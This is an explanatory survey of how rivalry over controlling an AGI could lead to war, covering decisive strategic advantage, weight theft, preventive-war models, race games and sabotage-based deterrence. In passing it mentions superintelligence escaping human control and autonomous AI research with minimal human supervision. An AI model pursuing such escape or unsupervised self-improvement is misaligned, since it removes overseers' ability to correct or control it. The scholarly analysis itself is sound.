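# Conflict over who controls a general AI, and whether it would make wars worse

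## What the contest would be about, and who would take part

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A superintelligence would be far better than humans at nearly all of these tasks. For more than a decade, philosophers, security analysts and people inside AI companies have argued that the first state or company to control such a system could dominate everyone else. Rivals who believed this might try to steal the system, take it over or stop its construction, and some writers think such an attempt could start a war between great powers. Others doubt that control would bring that much power, or that nuclear-armed states would fight over it.

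### The system and the project behind it

Definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes checking for it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require the level of the most competent humans on most tasks, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it in every cognitive domain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all such definitions, on the grounds that human cognition is not general either and that a definition nobody can measure hardly counts as one. A government trying to decide whether a rival had built AGI would therefore have no agreed definition to apply. The contest depends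 less on whether a system counts as AGI than on how much power it confers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that something other than AGI might confer enough.

A frontier AI project, meaning one that builds the most capable systems of its day, needs compute, data and algorithms. Compute covers the chips, data centres and power used to train and run a system. Training turns these inputs into model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the finished system. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Anyone who obtains the weights skips that expense. To use them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. RAND put the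 cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A conversation would therefore cost little, but running thousands of copies as a research workforce would take a large stock of chips, which many thieves would lack.

The staff and their know-how are harder to guard than a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas techniques are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. These techniques are also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of techniques could get the same performance with an eighth of the compute.

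### Why the owner might gain a decisive advantage

The strategic argument goes back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the condition that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

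Bostrom's argument depends on the size of the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical cases he looked at, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. Whether such a gap matters depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the gap is six months and the transition takes ten years, the follower is never far behind, but if the transition takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes faster and faster, would make the transition short. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how the leader could then use its AI to interfere with rivals' AI development before building up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage.

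Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote a dissent that Grace published beside her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A team with $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump to reach the same total, so this part of the objection is weaker for very large projects, but the part about technologies spreading does not depend on the budget. Christiano also granted that a very fast change in capabilities could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, so the main dispute is over how fast capabilities would change.

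Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known political version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when, he said, the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough. He expected the advantage to hold even against a nuclear-armed enemy.

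Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't support that last claim. It also concerns weapons that the coalition had already built and deployed, whereas a lead in AI research would first have to be turned into manufactured weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier work on general-purpose technologies that gives reasons to doubt that AI would quickly produce military dominance. They add that an AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI was only slightly behind. If capability came in numbered levels, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitor was at 15, and the competitor would have a strong incentive to steal or sabotage before the gap grew that wide.

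### How near AGI is thought to be

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates have fallen quickly since, that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Two heads of AI companies have given earlier dates than the survey, though their firms gain from the expectation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields could come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of three to five years. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, since AI should match a well-educated adult before it beats humans at nearly everything. The rest of the difference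 comes from disagreement over whether AI will speed up its own development and how long new ideas take to get through procurement and production.

### Stealing, seizing and halting

A thief who steals a model's weights copies them, so the owner still has the model. In March 2023 a powerful language model belonging to Meta leaked online. Meta could still use the model but had lost control over who else used it. According to RAND, this kind of event has happened at least once, and arguably twice, among the most capable models of their time. The owner of an AGI could lose its entire lead this way. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal an automated AI researcher and start an intelligence explosion of its own, with fewer precautions. Because the owner keeps its copy, it may not notice the theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for much tighter security, claims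 that all the leading US laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, though this does not show that anyone has taken weights. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level means protection against the most serious efforts of a well-resourced state.

Seizure transfers the compute, the staff or the legal authority over them, so the owner loses what the new holder gains. The simplest example is a government that takes over a company in its own territory. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a program need not involve a takeover, but a strong version would put a company's engineers and data centres under state command. In *IV. The Project*,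 part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected something like this to follow a frightening demonstration and agreement among scientists and officials that superintelligence was close. The company would lose control, but little might change for the country, since the same people would go on running the same machines.

An invader might capture another country's data centres, but the staff could flee and the defender could wreck the machines. The places where advanced chips are made may be more tempting targets. A large share of these chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China.

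Halting a project denies its owner the system without giving it to anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a missile strike on a rival's data centre would stop the work there almost at once, and that no company could currently fend off a well-resourced attacker. The owner would lose machines and time, but if copies of the weights survived elsewhere, the strike would only delay the work, perhaps briefly. Unlike a thief, though, the attacker needs no chips or engineers of its own, so a state with no hope of building an AGI could still stop someone else's. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, relies on an AGI project being easier to stop than to build.

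A halt can also apply to everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI development worldwide, then use them until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume. An owner who accepted this would give up the advantage of controlling a general AI, but so would its rivals. A strike on one country's project would leave its rivals free to continue.

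### The parties and their motives

Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought China would join the race as soon as its leaders took AGI seriously, by building more power capacity and data centres than the United States and stealing the algorithms.

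A state may also come into conflict with its own companies. Bostrom expected that if large powers saw an intelligence explosion coming, they would want to monitor or take control of the projects involved, though they might not notice a small secret one. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Christiano said that an economically dominant AI firm seemed to him much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start plundering the rest of the world. But governments may not need to take over. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AGI turns out to be an ingredient in thousands of products rather than a single all-purpose oracle and army, a state can protect its military uses without owning the whole industry.

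Factions within a state or company might fight over control of the AI. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks how long someone would have to hold a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee or a few days for a military coup. If so, the AI's owner could change overnight. Factions would also have a reason to act early if, as Aschenbrenner argues, a leader with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or revolts.

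Some people want nobody to have AGI, at least for now. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence, if built soon, to escape human control and probably to cause human extinction. They favor agreements among governments. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that builders and opponents of godlike machines would fight a major war. An agreement would still need some way of dealing with a country that refuses to stop, so a wish to protect everyone could lead to a confrontation.

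A single government may want AGI for itself, want to keep it from its rival, and fear that anybody's AGI would escape control. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quotes an account of sabotage in which a state has reason to attack a rival's project both if the rival might lose control of its AI and if the rival might succeed in controlling it. IAPS likewise observes that from China's point of view, an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better than American dominance. Fear of an accident and fear of domination call for different remedies. Proof that a rival's AI does exactly what its makers tell it would reassure a government that feared an accident but alarm one that feared domination, because an obedient AI makes a better weapon.

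### Two separate questions

Writers often conflate how likely the contest is to cause a war with how destructive that war would be. Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios for the risk of "war", meaning a conflict between great powers over AI that causes catastrophic harm. They rate the risk as low under a worldwide halt, medium under light regulation like today's, and high under both a US national project and a standoff in which countries threaten sabotage. These ratings are their own judgements, and "high" could mean a fair chance of a limited war or a small chance of an enormous one.

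Expected deaths depend on both how likely a war is and how many people it would kill. As a hypothetical example, if AI raised the chance of a great-power war in some decade from 1 to 2 per cent but cut the deaths in such a war to a tenth, expected deaths would fall to a fifth of what they were. If AI instead halved the chance of war and raised the deaths tenfold, expected deaths would rise fivefold.

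We cannot infer how much the likelihood of war would change from how much its severity would change, or the reverse, because a single cause can push them in opposite directions. A weapon that disarms an enemy in an afternoon may tempt its owner to attack but also shorten the war. Fear of nuclear retaliation may make wars rarer but far worse when they happen. Aschenbrenner's casualty figures from the Gulf War are evidence of how one-sided a war can be once it has begun, but they do not help us judge whether the leader in AI would start one or whether a frightened rival would strike first.

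## Theories of war: why rivals might fight over an AI instead of bargaining

Both sides in a war over an AI would lose lives and money, and the fighting might destroy the AI as well. They would do better to agree on roughly the division that the war would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and asked why states sometimes fail to reach it.

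Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 40 to each on average (half of 100, less 10), so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. Even a greedy state would rather have 55 for certain than gamble, so greed doesn't explain why they would fight. Fear of a rival's AI doesn't explain it by itself either, because a frightened state could demand limits on the AI, or a share in it, in exchange for not attacking.

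Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives essentially two reasons why governments fight instead of bargaining. The first is that they have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. The second is a commitment problem: a bargain can fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Fearon also considered stakes that nobody can divide, but thought them less important because states can usually trade something else to even out a deal.

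### Secrets, and whether rivals could share an AI

In the example above, suppose each state believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each now values a war at 60, and no division of 100 gives 60 to both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but a state that admits weakness gets a worse deal, so neither can take the other's word. Proving strength can also reduce it, since a government that demonstrated an AI-made cyberweapon would show the enemy which vulnerability to patch.

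Rendall and colleagues think AI would make this kind of mistake more common. Inspectors can't count AI in the same way as planes and missiles, and tests of what a system can do are often very inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. But they also say AGI could help by supplying better information, helping to monitor arms control agreements, and advising leaders with less of the emotion and wishful thinking that distort human judgement.

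An AI is unusually easy to divide in one respect, since two governments could each have a complete copy of its weights. They could also split the compute chip by chip, or own a project jointly and share the profits. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists shared control and side payments (compensation in something else, such as money or territory) as the standard solutions when a stake can't be divided. Both seem possible with an AI.

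Rivals can't both have the lead. If control of the first superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, handing over a copy of the weights gives that advantage away. Even so, both sides would prefer some bargains to war. They could agree to keep their AI capabilities equal, or to both stop short of superintelligence. In principle, they could draw lots for the lead, with odds that matched their chances in a war, and avoid the destruction of a war. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result, and the winner would have no reason to treat the loser well. For similar reasons, Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war and that scholars should treat them as commitment problems.

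Sharing the weights creates the same problem. A copy cannot be taken back, and a recipient with more chips can run more instances, train the system further and pull ahead. The other side would have to rely on a promise not to do this.

### When a declining state does better to attack

A state launches a preventive attack to avoid facing a stronger rival later, even if that rival has no plans to attack anyone. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike.

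Powell (2004) compared models of coups, secessionist civil wars and wars between states, and found the same commitment problem in all of them. In each, the parties are dividing a stream of benefits but cannot commit to how they will divide it in future. A short derivation shows when this problem leads to war between a declining state and a rising one.

Suppose the disputed stake yields benefits worth 1 each year. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but if it waits a year, that probability falls to q and stays there. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on. War does damage worth a per year to the declining state and b per year to its rival, both as shares of the stake. A benefit received next year is worth d times the same benefit now, where the discount factor d is a little below 1.

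If the declining state fights now, it gets p − a per year on average. Over all future years this comes to (p − a)/(1 − d), because 1 + d + d² and so on adds up to 1/(1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year on the rival could get 1 − q − b a year by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state can have at most q + b. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(q + b)/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d gives the condition for a preventive war:

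p − a > (1 − d) + d(q + b)

The rising state would promise more than q + b to avoid being attacked, but by the time it has to keep that promise, it will be strong enough to break it. Both sides know this, so they would fight even if they had better intelligence and agreed on every number in the formula.

Two invented cases, both with d = 0.9 and b = 0.1, show how the condition applies to AI. In the first, a laggard, meaning a state whose rival is about to get AGI first, expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, so the laggard does better to attack if its war costs are below 0.5 − 0.235 = 0.265. In the second, a state owns the only AGI and expects its chance to fall from 0.95 to 0.5 as a rival catches up. The right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the owner does better to attack if its war costs are below 0.95 − 0.64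 = 0.31.

Both states lose 45 percentage points, and their thresholds are nearly the same. The owner's is slightly higher because its rival has less to offer it. Receiving the whole stake for a year is a large improvement on the 0.15 the laggard can expect later, but a smaller one on the 0.6 the owner can expect. These assumptions favor peace as much as possible, since they give the declining state the best terms its rival would ever accept. If the rival gave up everything this year but conceded as little as it could afterwards, the thresholds would rise to 0.40 for the laggard and 0.85 for the owner.

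The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over nine years, by 5 points a year. Its rival could compensate it for each year's loss as it happened, so the laggard would have no reason to attack even if fighting would do it no harm. On this account, an intelligence explosion is dangerous because it would shift power too quickly for the rival to compensate the laggard gradually.

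The threat of nuclear retaliation raises a, the attacker's expected cost of war. If a war without nuclear weapons costs the attacker 0.1, and retaliation would cost it a further 3, or three times everything in dispute, then a 5.5 per cent chance of retaliation raises the laggard's expected costs to 0.265, and a 7 per cent chance raises the owner's to 0.31. If the chances are higher than these, neither gains by attacking. This result holds only while the victim can still retaliate, which some writers think an AI lead could prevent. It also depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it doesn't attack. If a government expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it as surely as bombs would, retaliation might add only 1 to its costs, the value of the stake itself, instead of 3. The chance of retaliation would then have to be 16.5 per cent to deter the laggard and 21 per cent to deter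 the owner.

In this model a rising state never starts the war, because waiting improves its position. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, and that earlier rational accounts took a state's growth as given. A stronger rival can interfere with a state's growth in AI, for example by refusing to sell it chips, and a state that expects this may no longer think that waiting will improve its position.

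The condition also applies inside a country. A faction of officers or officials who believed Aschenbrenner's prediction about obedient robotic soldiers would be a declining party in this sense. It could bargain for guarantees today but could not enforce them once the robots arrived.

### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct study of whether AGI would set off such a war. They set aside whether AGI is technically near and examined what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the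 rival seems.

The first three variables correspond roughly to terms in the formula. The shift is the drop from p to q, effectiveness affects p, and the costs are a. The formula also assumes that a stronger rival will demand as much as it can from the weaker state, and the last variable corrects this assumption. Burdette and Demelash count both armed conflict and excessive demands as forms of conflict that a state might think inevitable. A state that expects neither has little reason to attack. Britain, for example, would be very unlikely to bomb a French data centre, however far ahead French AI got, because it expects neither from France.

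Burdette and Demelash then applied the variables to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to start a preventive war to stop a rival from catching up than other states would be to start one to prevent that monopoly.

The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main finding but words it differently. The first version's framework was about the risks of "preventive war", and its three scenarios were ways in which pressure might lead to such wars. The later version's framework and scenarios concern "preventive military action", and it uses the term "preventive attacks" in the finding that they are more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The low probability still refers to war. The new wording is more careful because a state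 can attack a data centre without starting a war, so a low probability of war doesn't rule out several limited strikes.

War is unlikely on this view because attacking makes sense only if a leader believes three things at once. The leader must believe that the rival's AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, that the rival is committed to destroying the leader's country, and that force can stop the project without setting off an equally fatal general war. Clark quotes the paper as saying that leaders who held all these beliefs "might roll the iron dice".

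The formula can show how confident a state must be in the first belief to attack. Suppose the laggard with war costs of 0.1 is unsure whether its rival's AGI will cut its chance of winning to 0.05 or leave it at 0.5. It gains by attacking only if it thinks the cut is more than 59 per cent likely. Few governments have that much confidence in a forecast about AI. An owner of AGI is better informed, since it has watched its own system work and knows what a rival would get. It might also have better weapons and defences, and so expect lower war costs. These advantages probably explain more of the finding about monopolies than the small gap between 0.265 and 0.31 does.

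Clark pointed out that if leaders attack only when they believe AGI will be very powerful, advisers who convince them of this make an attack more likely. Keeping leaders uninformed is also a poor option, and a leader who learned the truth late would have less time to try anything other than force.

Burdette and Demelash propose making attacks less useful. If AGI requires enormous computing facilities, a country could disperse and harden them and build in redundancy, so that no single strike stops the work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds its strategy around resilience. It would have the United States make avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI its first priority, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the formula, resilience lowers the attacker's p. But hardening takes years, and rivals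 can watch it happen. A rival that can destroy a project today but expects to be unable to next year is again a declining state, so it has a reason to attack soon.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the premises used to justify an American race for superintelligence imply that the race is dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If all that is true, China and Russia must regard an American project as a threat to their existence, and would be rational to risk a war to stop it.

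Katzke and Futerman accept that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. They expect an adversary to look for something smaller, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, or conceivably a few tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so the attacker could hope that the United States would hold back. The availability of non-nuclear options might even make an attack more likely, since they look less likely to provoke full retaliation. (They call these attacks "preemptive", but in the terms used here they are preventive.)

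They allow three exceptions. A race would not carry this risk if adversaries failed to see how important superintelligence was, but this contradicts the premise that governments are well informed. The risk would also be absent if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large. The most plausible exception is that adversaries might think they could win the race themselves. This is uncomfortable for advocates of racing, because it implies that the danger of an attack on the United States would be lowest while the race was close and would grow as the United States pulled ahead.

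Chinese or Russian planners would not need to guess at the intentions behind the project, because American companies have stated them publicly. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991".

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Burdette and Demelash less than it seems. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage without arguing for it, so they conclude only that the risk of war is high if governments come to believe in such an advantage. Burdette and Demelash also find the danger greatest when leaders hold that belief, but add that the combination of beliefs involved is uncommon. The two papers differ mainly over whether an attacker could expect a limited strike to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a government might expect this. That seems a bad bet against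 the United States, which has thousands of nuclear warheads and would just have lost its most valuable technology, but a desperate government might still make it. *Demonstrating Restraint* ranks the literature on this point, with Burdette and Demelash at the low end and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, at the high end.

Rendall and colleagues fall in between, and some of their reasons for expecting war don't depend on a calculated preventive attack. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might tempt some states to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. This would appeal most to weaker states that were losing ground, which also have the best reasons for a preventive attack. Fear that the balance of power was shifting, even if groundless, could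 also make governments quick to use force.

They also give reasons for doubt. Rapid growth might ease the scarcity that countries fight over, and AGI might let governments make binding commitments, which would remove the cause of the problem. Some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and a laggard that can steal the technology next year does not need to bomb it now. Fearon himself has written about AI in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent could be thwarted by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, q never falls to 0.05 for a nuclear power, and the laggard in the example faces no threat that would justify a war.

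### Two game models of the race

Preventive war becomes an issue only if somebody races ahead, and two RAND papers use game theory to model when countries will race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country is certain to get AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents disasters such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

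A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. With A at 10, B at 4 and x at 0.3, the gain is 1.2. The table shows what happens when the shared cost is slightly below or above 1.2.

| Shared cost c | Both at baseline pace | One accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 each | 7.2 for it, 4.8 for the other | 6 each |
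| 2 | 7 each | 6.2 for it, 3.8 for the other | 5 each |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, although both would be better off if neither did it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and any agreement to slow down is likely to collapse. When c is 2, accelerating is a mistake unless the other country does it too. This is a coordination game, in which neither country has a reason to change course if both are cautious or both are racing. Katzke and Futerman believe superintelligence puts states in this second situation, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that c must be large when A is, because a system that could overwhelm a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control.

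The model supports them up to a point. As long as the losing country ends up with something, (0.5 − x)(A − B) can't exceed half of A, so an expected loss from disaster of more than half the prize always produces the coordination game. But Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, and a government that expected the winner to dominate or destroy it would put B far below zero. The fear that leads a lagging country to consider an attack therefore also makes it race harder. If B falls from 4 to −10 in the example, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 1.2 to 4, and a shared loss of 2 no longer deters anyone.

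Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress. When the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, two countries with fixed strategies will both stay at the baseline pace only if this earns each of them enough more per round than accelerating alone would. In the example with c at 1, the extra earnings needed are about 0.02 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, 0.2 at 50 per cent and 1.8 at 90 per cent. This condition is hard to meet however soon AGI is likely to arrive, because faster development usually brings in customers sooner.

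Countries can cooperate more easily if each threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. This threat can deter cheating even when a single round of it would benefit the cheater, provided that steady caution is better for each country than a permanent race and that AGI probably won't arrive soon. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. The threat also requires that each side can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues put most of their hopes in verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. A project built in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers would be much harder to police.

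Neither country can choose war as a move in this game, and war appears only as part of c, a fixed loss that both countries suffer whether one of them accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country is no safer for being cautious, so its best reply is always to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed loss among the assumptions that future work could change, along with equal payoffs for both countries and the absence of any advantage to coming second.

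Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes hostile acts among the players' options. The players are the United States and China, and in the simplest version each does best to sabotage the other, though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. Abraham and colleagues were less pessimistic about repeated play, finding that it could help or hurt depending on interim earnings and how near AGI was. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others.

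In both papers, cooperation depends on risks that the rivals share. Neither paper measures those risks, and the payoffs are assumptions, so a government can use the models to work out which beliefs would lead to which behaviour, but not which beliefs are true. The rival's beliefs matter just as much, because in every game that Abraham and colleagues examined, a country has reason to accelerate if it expects the other to.

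### Promising not to use the advantage

The leader in an AI race could try to make losing less frightening for its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might commit itself not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that would let it easily "trample" them. The commitment would be meant to prevent a war that would be terrible for the United States too. During the Cold War, the American government sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

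In the preventive-war formula, such a promise would raise the declining state's future share above the q + b that its rival must concede anyway. The laggard with war costs of 0.1 expects 0.15 of the stake each year after the shift, and would keep the peace if it could count on a third. A promise of half the stake would be enough if the laggard thought it had a 52 per cent chance of holding and expected to get 0.15 otherwise. If it expected to get nothing should the promise fail, the chance would have to be 67 per cent.

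*Demonstrating Restraint* makes the same point without numbers. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one for conquest. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs, and a promise might only have to last until the balance of power changed again.

The hard case, and the one people fear most, is a rival that is sure the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two difficulties. The first, which it calls the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would deter the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country many times richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions also change, because elections replace leaders, and leaders who had no wish to conquer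 anyone may develop one when conquest becomes easy.

Governments usually make a promise believable by arranging a penalty for breaking it, which is called "tying hands". A president might pledge in public to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would object if he or she broke the pledge. This works badly for superintelligence. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish cheating by refusing later deals, but a conquered state won't be offered any to refuse. An aggressive government would make the same pledge, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it, so a rival learns very little from the pledge.

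*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible to trample a rival. These address both problems, since a rival doesn't need to trust a government that can't attack it. Proposals that could start now include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern an AI's behaviour, hardware that prevents AIs from having certain capabilities, and rules on who may use the systems and who may authorise war. The more effective mechanisms, such as defensive "active shields" for the rival, depend on technologies that don't exist yet.

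A bare promise not to exploit superintelligence isn't very credible, and a rival certain of defeat would be foolish to stake its survival on one. Physical limits are better, but whoever controlled a superintelligence could probably use it to design chips without the limits or to retrain the model without the rules. The limits would reassure a rival most if it could inspect them and still had some means to resist or retaliate if they failed. Restraint is more likely to reassure a government that is merely worried, as most governments are today. Such a government needs only enough confidence to prefer waiting to a war with a nuclear power, and vague promises backed by a few visible limits might provide that.

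## Threatening or using force to stop an AI project

A state that is behind in AI could threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to superintelligence, rather than rely on the leader's promises. The leader could make the same threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems.

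They predict that powerful states will sabotage AI projects that threaten them, even if nobody plans a system for doing so, and recommend that governments organise threats of sabotage so that nobody has to carry them out.

### Why sabotage might be the default

A government whose rival is close to superintelligence may fear both domination and an accident, and promises of restraint may do little to reassure it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" before anyone finishes them.

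Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry most about an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's research, in which AI assists people. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion, and people would be supervising the work least at that point, so it raises fears of both domination and an accident.

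Governments also have the means to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have lax security. Powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take the owner a long time and slow its research.

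A state could choose from several levels of action, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder. The lowest is espionage, followed by covert sabotage (such as degrading a training run), open cyberattacks, and kinetic strikes on data centres. The highest is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, describes how these threats are meant to keep the peace if the United States is ahead of China in AI. In this account, China would rather risk a war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather accept limits on its AI than fight China. If both governments understand this, they settle for slower development and neither attacks.

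Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measures to stop a misunderstanding or a small attack from growing into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and prepare cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles. Spies, and later AI-assisted inspectors, would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. Governments would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance.

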